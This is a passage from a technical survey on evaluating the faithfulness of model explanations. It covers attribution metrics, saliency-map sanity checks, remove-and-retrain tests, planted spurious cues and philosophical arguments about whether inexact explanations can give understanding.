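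More recent comparisons find some agreement among measures. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, reports that five faithfulness measures rank explanation methods similarly, while infidelity and monotonicity correlate with none of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a measure that builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on new cases. The measure's rank correlation with infidelity was only 0.12 across all 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, but averaged 0.43 within a single combination. The second figure is the relevant one for choosing a method for a particular model, and it is still far from full agreement.

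### One requirement with parts left open

Shanklin and colleagues try to explain why these measures differ. They argue that a measure of faithfulness has three parts. Somebody has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model's response, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

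where e is the explanation, ν is the distribution from which the comparisons ω come, ℓ is the mark for each comparison, and A combines the marks, usually by taking the mean. They rebuild eight published measures in this form and prove that each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Measure | Comparison input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
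| Infidelity | input after a random change | attributions predict the change in score | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random set of features replaced | larger total attribution goes with a larger drop | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | score drops | single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked features disturbed, a few more each time | score drops | mean |
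| PGI | noise added to top-ranked features | score moves in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | score stays high | single comparison |
| Insertion | top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image, step by step | score is high | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to all other features | score hardly moves | mean |

The choice of comparisons can change the result even within one measure. Suppose an explanation of the lenient lender's refusal gives each fault 0.5, its Shapley value. If the comparisons remove both faults together, the predicted and actual drops are both 1, so infidelity is 0. If they remove one fault at a time, the predicted drop is 0.5 but the actual drop is still 1, so infidelity is 0.25. An explanation that gives each fault 1 has an infidelity of 0 on single removals and 1 on joint removals.

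*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces a removed feature.

Another option is to compare the applicant with real people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) also uses the term sufficiency, but for the share of cases fitting the explanation that get the same output as the case being explained. If a fifth of the lenient lender's applicants with a missed payment are also new in their jobs, the explanation "missed payment" scores 0.2. In a town where nine tenths of them are, it scores 0.9 under the same lending rule. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to assess faithfulness again wherever they use a system. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can perhaps ignore marsupials in North America,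 but not in Australia.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is one requirement, incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but checking accuracy requires a definite claim. A bare list of features might mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A list of numbers might be a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, or only a ranking. The general requirement does not specify which claim to check, and each measure of faithfulness specifies it differently.

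### Two other readings of the disagreement

Noise can't fully explain why the measures disagree. If they were all noisy readings of a single quantity, better measures would converge. But sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict even for the two lenders, where the rules are fully known and the calculations involve no sampling.

In Barr and colleagues' experiment, PGI probably failed to track the swapped explanations because it was measuring something other than features' contributions, not because it was measuring contributions badly. In a logistic regression, how far the score moves when we add noise to a feature depends on the feature's coefficient and not on the person's own value. The swapped explanations were coefficients multiplied by values. Swapping them between people makes them wrong about contributions but not systematically worse at picking out large coefficients, which is mostly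 what PGI rewards.

A similar point may explain why infidelity differs from the other metrics in *DocXEval*. Doubling every attribution leaves the ranking of features and all correlations unchanged, but it changes infidelity, which compares the attributions with the size of the drop in the model's output.

Still, some measures are poor. Scoring an explanation by its resemblance to others rewards a bad explanation whenever most of the candidates are bad, as Barr and colleagues themselves point out. Such faults are also hard to find, because the true attributions are unknown for most models. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), the measures therefore usually show only roughly how methods compare, not how good any of them is.

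Alternatively, people who measure faithfulness may have different concepts in mind, as people who argue about fairness often do. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, since each checks the explanation against the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This is true, but their scheme admits only measures that work this way. It excludes tests that retrain the model, for example, so the measures share a standard partly because of how they were selected.

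Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a table that stores the score of every possible applicant. The outputs are the same, so any explanation gets the same result on all eight measures for the table as for the formula. But "the model adds 5 points for each year in the job" describes a step that only the formula carries out. Whether the explanation is equally faithful to both depends on whether faithfulness concerns a model's behaviour or its inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of a model's reasoning process, but they find that many tests rely on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

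Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the stricter view for models designed to be interpretable. They require the variables named in an explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. They also accept only tests that alter the model in ways its training prepared it for, which rules out deleting words if the model was not trained on text with gaps. The rule about tests fits well into the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues because it is another choice of comparisons, but the rule about computation does not fit, because no set of output scores could show whether a model satisfies it.

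Incomplete specification therefore best explains why the eight measures differ, and Shanklin and colleagues claim no more than that. Choosing between the eight would not resolve the separate dispute about behaviour and inner workings.

### Faithful for what?

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep proving that explanation methods are not strictly faithful. An explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so it will always be wrong on some inputs. They want faithfulness to be graded by degree instead, so that people can say when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a certain model or kind of input, which requires knowing what the explanation is for.

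Shanklin and colleagues decide what faithfulness requires by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves, and they apply this approach to American credit notices. The lenient lender's letter shows how much can depend on the purpose. The refused applicant wants to know what to put right, so comprehensiveness is the right test for him. The letter serves him well because he would have got the loan without the missed payment. A debt adviser may want to know whether this lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment. She needs an explanation that passes the test of sufficiency, and if she relies on this letter she will wrongly send clients with steady jobs elsewhere. Whether the letter is faithful depends on which of these questions it is supposed to answer.

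## Testing whether saliency maps follow the model

Anyone can see whether the bright part of a saliency map lies on the dog in a photograph, but that doesn't show whether the map depends on the model. In 2018, researchers began testing for this dependence and found that some popular kinds of map looked much the same for a trained network and an untrained one.

### How the maps are computed

Let S(x) be the model's score for one class, such as "pneumonia", on the image x. A *gradient map* gives pixel i the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone brightens.

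A pixel can matter to the score and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose the score depends on only two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and equals x₁ + x₂ capped at 1. When both pixels are at 1, the sum is 2, so a slight change to either leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are 0. The saliency map is blank, although turning both pixels black would lower the score from 1 to 0.

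*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradients on the way from a reference input x̄, usually a black image, to the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Each pixel therefore gets 0.5, and these values add up to the whole score. But the first factor is zero for any pixel that equals the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel always gets 0, even if the model treats darkness there as a sign of disease.

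*Grad-CAM* uses the inside of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and its last layer of filters produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid Aᵏ has high values where the network has found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all the cells of a grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero:

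Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one grid has a weight of 0.5 and contains 4 in its top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and another has a weight of −0.5 and contains 2 in every cell. The top left cell gets 2 − 1 = 1. The others get −1, which becomes 0, so only the top left corner of the map is bright. The software then stretches the map over the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the grid for a photograph 224 pixels wide has only 7 × 7 cells, so each covers a patch 32 pixels across. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM as a heuristic without solid theoretical backing.

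A bright region means something different in each map. In a gradient map, it marks pixels where a small change would move the score most. In integrated gradients, it marks pixels whose difference from the reference accounts for much of the score. In Grad-CAM, it marks places where the network detected patterns that tend to raise the score. None of these maps shows which pattern the network detected or whether that region alone would have produced the label. For example, a bright patch on a dog's neck could come from a model that recognises fur or from one that recognises collars.

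### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from output to input. They did the same to smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

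Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. *Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Many people like these maps because they look sharp and clean.

For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

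The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when calculated from absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A simple example shows how both results can be correct. If a model's score is a weighted sum of pixels, integrated gradients with a black reference multiplies each pixel by its weight. If two such models with unrelated random weights are given a black image where a digit's ink (value 1) fills a fifth of the pixels, both maps are 0 on the background, so both show the digit. The rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98 for absolute values and about 0 when signs are kept.

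Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure. Its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation when compared by structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) shows the same problem in newer work. It applied the weight test to a new type of image classifier and found more similarity between the maps by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

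Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. Similar maps would then not result from a flaw in the method.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one, each image showed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation marked both objects when the network was random, but only the espresso when the network had learned the task. In another, the images were digits with added shapes. One network had learned to classify the digit and another the shape, and the maps for each network marked the object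 it had learned to classify. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well.

Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the model, though their evidence consists mostly of example images compared by eye. The practical warning from 2018 still holds, because people mostly apply these maps to ordinary photographs with one object in the middle, where a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing map. But the test has not held up as a way to sort methods into good and bad ones. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using constructed images like theirs to find which method works best for a given task.

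### Removing the bright pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see how much the model's accuracy falls. But photographs full of grey holes are unlike anything in the model's training data, and the holes alone may lower its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information.

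Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network from scratch. If the map is good, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They applied 18 ways of ranking pixels to three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives the accuracy (%) after they removed 90% of the pixels.

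| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edges in the image | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| VarGrad (from gradients) | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

All three basic maps did worse than a random choice of pixels and worse than an edge filter that does not use the model. VarGrad, which computes the map for 15 noisy copies of an image and records how much each pixel's value in the map varies, did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

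The maps did poorly partly because ranking pixels from most positive to most negative leaves the strongly negative ones in the image until last, even though they can be just as informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, the basic maps became slightly better than random.

Retraining also introduces a different model. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their collars and the map correctly marks the collars. When the collars are removed, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by their ears. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, arguing that a large fall is good evidence for a map, but no fall could mean either that the pixels were unimportant or that other pixels carried the same information. They removed pixels in several stages, hoping to see when the last copy of that information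 disappeared.

The holes can also reveal the answer. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, an accurate map leads to a hole where the object was, and the new network can learn the answer from the hole's position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this problem in ordinary images. A network they trained only on the shapes of the holes picked the right one of ten classes almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

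They repaired the test by filling in the removed pixels less conspicuously, and called the new version ROAD, for *remove and debias*. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. The new filling raised the rank correlation between ranking the methods by removing important pixels first and ranking them by removing unimportant pixels first from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also made so little difference to the rankings that they dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

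A further objection applies to both versions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can score better while containing less information about the model. In their example, images have two pixels and the correct label is the value of the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model relies on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another map always marks the first pixel, so it reveals nothing about the model, but it gets the better score because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label.

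Something similar happens with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add information about it. One kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that Grad-CAM did slightly better than its own method under ROAR. The paper suggested that smoothness might be the reason, and smoothing its own maps largely removed Grad-CAM's advantage.

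The tests reward blurred maps because a solid hole destroys more of a picture than scattered dots do. When Song and colleagues covered half of each bird photograph with scattered random pixels, a retrained network still got 71% right, compared with 28% when a single random rectangle covered the same area. This casts doubt on VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the basic maps removed scattered pixels. VarGrad may have done well because it identifies what the network uses, or because its holes destroy more of the picture. The ranking of methods has not held up well since 2018, although the warning about unfamiliar images has.

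### Planting a false cue

If researchers make a model rely on a feature they have chosen, they know what a correct saliency map should highlight. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to test whether maps help someone who doesn't suspect a problem. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays.

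The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to all training images of one class. The cue was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a slightly blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty received the tag "MGH". To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They considered a model defective if more than 85% of the images moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

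On hand X-rays with the tag, maps of the defective model resembled the correct map, which marks only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.65 for gradients, 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, also resembled that tag-only map, with similarities of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.61. A map that highlights the tag may therefore be a false alarm. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

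The engineer's real problem is that she doesn't know to look at images with the tag. On X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of the defective and normal models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37. But she has only one model, so she can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible false cues. Without a warning, the median rating of the defective model was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, which average gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The maps made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the model. With a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps again gave the defective model a median rating of 3, against 4 for the normal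 model. The defective model's median rating was as low as 2 only among people who had been warned and had seen a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user specified in advance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the similarity scores because heat maps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 for resemblance to the correct map, against 1.000 for ideal ones. As an alternative, they trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell, from a heat map alone, which kind of model had produced it. On maps from models it had never seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing would give 50%. For images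 of the cue's class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84%, 90% and 86% of the time.

The maps often contain information about a hidden cue even when people can't see it. The 2022 result on people who suspect nothing still holds, but it partly reflects the limits of human vision. Cardozo and colleagues hope for tools that extract this information, but they trained their own classifier on 140 models with known defects, a collection that hospitals don't have.

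### A breast MRI classifier in 2026

Most of these tests used convolutional networks and everyday photographs. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of map on a *vision transformer*, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and computes "attention" weights for how much each patch draws on the others. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested it on 116 of their 1,022 scans. It classified 57% of these correctly and found 53% of the malignant cases.

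For each map, they removed patches from the most to the least important, 5% at a time, and averaged the model's confidence across these steps. A good map makes confidence fall early, which gives a low average. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, giving them the darkest value in the scan, or leaving the pixels unchanged and excluding the patches from the network's attention.

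| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. With black patches, every map looked about as bad as a random order, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. The patches were far darker than anything in the real scans, so the model probably lost confidence wherever they appeared. When Poolpol and colleagues excluded patches from attention instead, the same maps were clearly better than random. They prefer this method because it leaves the rest of the image untouched, although a scan with missing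 patches still differs from the complete scans the classifier was trained on.

The best-scoring method changed from column to column and with the type of test. Grad-CAM led when patches were added back to an empty image, and Gradient Attention Rollout led when only the first 30% of removals counted. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap every time, so these reversals are weak evidence of a real difference between them. The firmer result is that both methods beat the other maps of this kind in most settings.

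The choice of class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, such as "malignant", while some attention maps are the same for every class. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's result went from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result of 0.512, and it dropped from joint first place to last among the averaged and attention maps. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific maps comes from being given the class to explain. But the averaged versions also counted negative gradients as positive, so the class was not the only change. Poolpol and colleagues say patch size can also affect such tests, but they did not vary it.

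In the malignant case shown, all the class-specific maps marked the lesion, and Grad-CAM's was the most diffuse. A doctor choosing by eye would probably have preferred one of the neater maps, most of which did worse than Grad-CAM's in the test.

How a network is trained also affects how faithful its saliency maps are. Arrighi and colleagues compared ordinary training with *supervised contrastive learning*, which teaches a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently. On two collections of everyday images, Grad-CAM maps tended to be more faithful after contrastive training, though they differed less from class to class. It remained unclear whether the maps also matched outlines that people had drawn around the objects. A good test result for Grad-CAM on one network is therefore weak evidence that its maps will be faithful on another.

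### Why an outline is persuasive

An object's outline can appear in a saliency map without any learning, as Adebayo and colleagues show with a very small network. Many saliency maps trace such outlines, and readers take them as a sign that the model has found the object. The network slides one random 3×3 filter across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In an area of even grey, either all nine results are positive or none are, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, only some are positive, so the value changes and the edge shows up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deeper networks.

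Integrated gradients has a second source of outlines because it multiplies by the image itself, so a white digit on a black background will appear in the map for almost any set of weights.

Suppose a radiologist sees a saliency map of a chest X-ray in which the lungs stand out sharply. She knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so she approves. But lungs have strong edges on any X-ray, and if an untrained network would give a similar map, the map is no evidence that this network learned anything about lungs. In that case, she has credited the model with anatomy she recognised herself. A developer can easily guard against this mistake by computing the same map for a copy of the network with random weights and showing the two maps side by side.

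### Which uses the tests support

The best-supported use of saliency maps is to follow up a specific suspicion about something visible in the image. If the engineer suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise her to compute the map on X-rays that contain the tag, for the class associated with it. Because the maps can give false alarms, she should then add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change. This measures the model's reliance directly, without a map, so the map mainly helps her decide what to check.

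Maps can also show which of several separate objects a model responds to, as with the espresso and the baboon, provided the method has worked on similar constructed images. The tests give much less support for reading fine detail from a map, or for choosing between methods by how sensible their maps look.

They don't support approving a model because its maps look right. The arthritis model could produce unremarkable maps for every X-ray without a tag, and a blurred background might never show up in the maps. An engineer with no particular suspicion would learn more by testing the model on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the tag.

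## Whether an inexact explanation can still give understanding

Developers can measure how far an explanation departs from its model, but they can't eliminate the departure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should therefore stop explaining complex models and use models simple enough to read. Several philosophers reply that physicists also understand the world through models they know to be partly false.

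### The case against

Rudin's argument runs as follows:

1. The explanation differs from the model. If the two matched everywhere, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. Wherever they differ, the explanation is false of the model.
3. The reader can't tell where they differ.
4. So the explanation gives no understanding of the model, and anyone who needs understanding should choose a simple model from the start.

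An explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Since nobody knows which cases those are, Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the explanation or the model.

That argument seems hasty if the errors are scattered at random, because many people would accept a 90% chance of being right. Suppose instead that a surrogate matches the lender's model for 900 of 1,000 applicants, and all 100 errors fall among the 200 applicants closest to the threshold. The surrogate is then right for half of those 200 and all of the other 800. If the lender printed this limit on its letters, the 800 could rely on their explanations. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the reader can't tell where the explanation fails.

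For Rudin, matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation that includes race can match the scores of a model that doesn't. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

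Critics in medicine make a similar case. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they give doctors a false impression of understanding the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report another objection from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that even a true account of how a model reached a diagnosis wouldn't show that a doctor should accept the diagnosis.

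Fleisher grants that explanations work differently from their models and don't match them perfectly, but he denies that this makes them unlikely to give significant understanding. His version of Rudin's argument leaves out the claim that the reader can't tell where the explanation fails, so his reply may not answer her.

### The reply from idealisation

An *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. Physics students learn how a block slides down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. They also learn the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P of n moles of gas to its volume V and temperature T (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other.

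For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 bar, within half a per cent of the result from the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Physicists still use the ideal gas law because they know that it fails at high pressure, so they can tell when not to rely on it.

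Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models work in the same way. On his account, a person understands a decision if she grasps information about what caused it and can use that information, and understanding comes in degrees. He lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not a mistake: it simplifies, it flags what makes no difference, and it directs attention to the causal pattern of interest. He thinks LIME shows all three, because it replaces a neural network with a weighted sum and gives unimportant features a weight of zero. He adds that the signs are only evidence of idealisation, and that the explanation must also be highly faithful to the model near the explained input.

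The comparison seems weakest on whether falsehoods are flagged. Anyone who studies gases knows that molecules interact, so a student who sees the interaction set to zero recognises the falsehood and infers that interaction hardly matters here. An applicant who sees a weight of zero on her postcode can't tell whether it is false, because she doesn't know whether the model uses postcodes. Fleisher says LIME warns its user when it can't find a reasonably faithful model, but LIME software checks its fit only on the samples it used for fitting.

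Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false explanation can be a good one, but objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim at, not whether they succeed. She compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but they let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, the model overstated the farms' share of the pollution and understated the motorways' share. At low pressure, the gas law distorts only what makes almost no difference to the result, whereas the nitrogen model distorted how much each source contributed, which was the question in dispute.

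One test Sullivan proposes is to remove any combination of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. This is a stricter version of the sufficiency test, which keeps only the features the explanation names. The lenient lender's letter fails both tests, while the strict lender's identical letter passes both. Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP would probably fail such tests, partly because researchers have built models for which both methods hid the most important feature.

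*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) limits its defence to scientific research. Oh requires researchers to know where an explanation departs from the model, state the range in which they rely on it and test what it suggests against evidence. In Oh's main example, a model learned to recognise type 2 diabetes from samples of pancreas tissue, and explanations of its outputs suggested that fat cells mattered. The researchers then measured how far the fat cells lay from the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones, and found that the distance was smaller in patients with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

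Those measurements would still hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the model, so inexact explanations do less harm in science. An applicant who receives a refusal letter has no comparable way to check the explanation it gives. Oh also admits having no measurable criterion for how far an explanation may depart from the truth.

Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations for doctors, and think doctors can benefit from *functional understanding*, such as the ability to predict how a model's output will change with its input. They cite an experiment in which radiologists with saliency maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than radiologists who saw only the model's output. This shows that the maps can be useful, but the radiologists may not have understood the model, since even a map that misrepresents the model can improve decisions.

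Most of the conditions that Hatherley and colleagues set concern things other than the explanation itself. They say doctors should also learn how the developers designed and tested the model, how reliable it is, and in which cases it tends to fail. Software can require doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's. On this view, post-hoc explanations are one tool among several.

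Functional understanding is a useful standard because mathematicians can test it. It requires that a reader can use an explanation to form a true belief about what the model would do with a different input.

### When an explanation is informative

Eric Günther and colleagues, who first posted *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* in 2025 and revised it in November 2026, ask what a reader learns from an explanation beyond what she learns from the output. For our applicant, the method goes like this:

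1. List every model that, as far as she knows, the lender might be using.
2. Keep the models that give her the score she actually got. Call this set F_predict.
3. Of these, keep the models that would also give her the same explanation. Call this set F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample S of other applicants, and compare the patterns of scores that the two sets can produce for them.

The explanation is *informative* if F_explain can produce fewer patterns than F_predict for at least some samples:

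Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

An explanation that rules out only a few models is not enough for understanding. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero at her own figures can rule out only the trees with a cut exactly there. The remaining trees could still give other people any score.

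Background knowledge makes a great difference. Suppose our applicant, who earns £30,000 and scored 45, learns that her score rises by 1 point per extra £1,000 at her income. If she knows that the score is a straight-line function of income, she can work out that £45,000 would bring her to the required 60. But suppose the model may also contain tiny wiggles, as in

score = x + 15 + 0.1 sin(100(x − 30))

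where x is her income in thousands of pounds. This score never differs from the lender's formula by more than a tenth of a point, yet its slope at £30,000 is 11. Anyone who extended that slope would expect 110 points from an extra £10,000, when the real gain is about 10. The slope of 11 is correct, but only for a raise of a few pounds.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative whenever such wiggles are possible, however small. They find the same pattern for other methods, including *anchors*. An anchor is a rule, such as "income under £35,000 and a missed payment", given with its *precision*, the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

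| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual, not certain to be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |

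A counterfactual that is certain to be the closest is informative even for unrestricted models. Suppose the applicant learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. By itself, this tells her the outcome of one hypothetical case, and an erratic model could still refuse her at £46,000. If the lender also guarantees that no smaller change to her file would have been enough, she learns that the model would refuse every case closer to her own. Most software searches for a nearby change and can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

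The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible model can produce each one through odd behaviour in a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere. A regulator who collected 10,000 letters could draw no certain conclusion about other applicants that the 10,000 decisions didn't already support.

This standard counts only conclusions that are certain. A regulator might reasonably dismiss wildly erratic models as unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to later research. The standard is also lenient, since an explanation passes even if it rules out behaviour only in a tiny region, and so may be informative without being useful. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful as hints to a developer looking for bugs. Their results cover tabular data, not images or text.

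### What attributions leave open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask the narrower question of whether a reader can tell from a feature's attribution how a small change in that feature would affect the output.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

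The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some reference inputs fall outside the range that interests the reader. Second, the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave in the given way inside that range and follow a bent line outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

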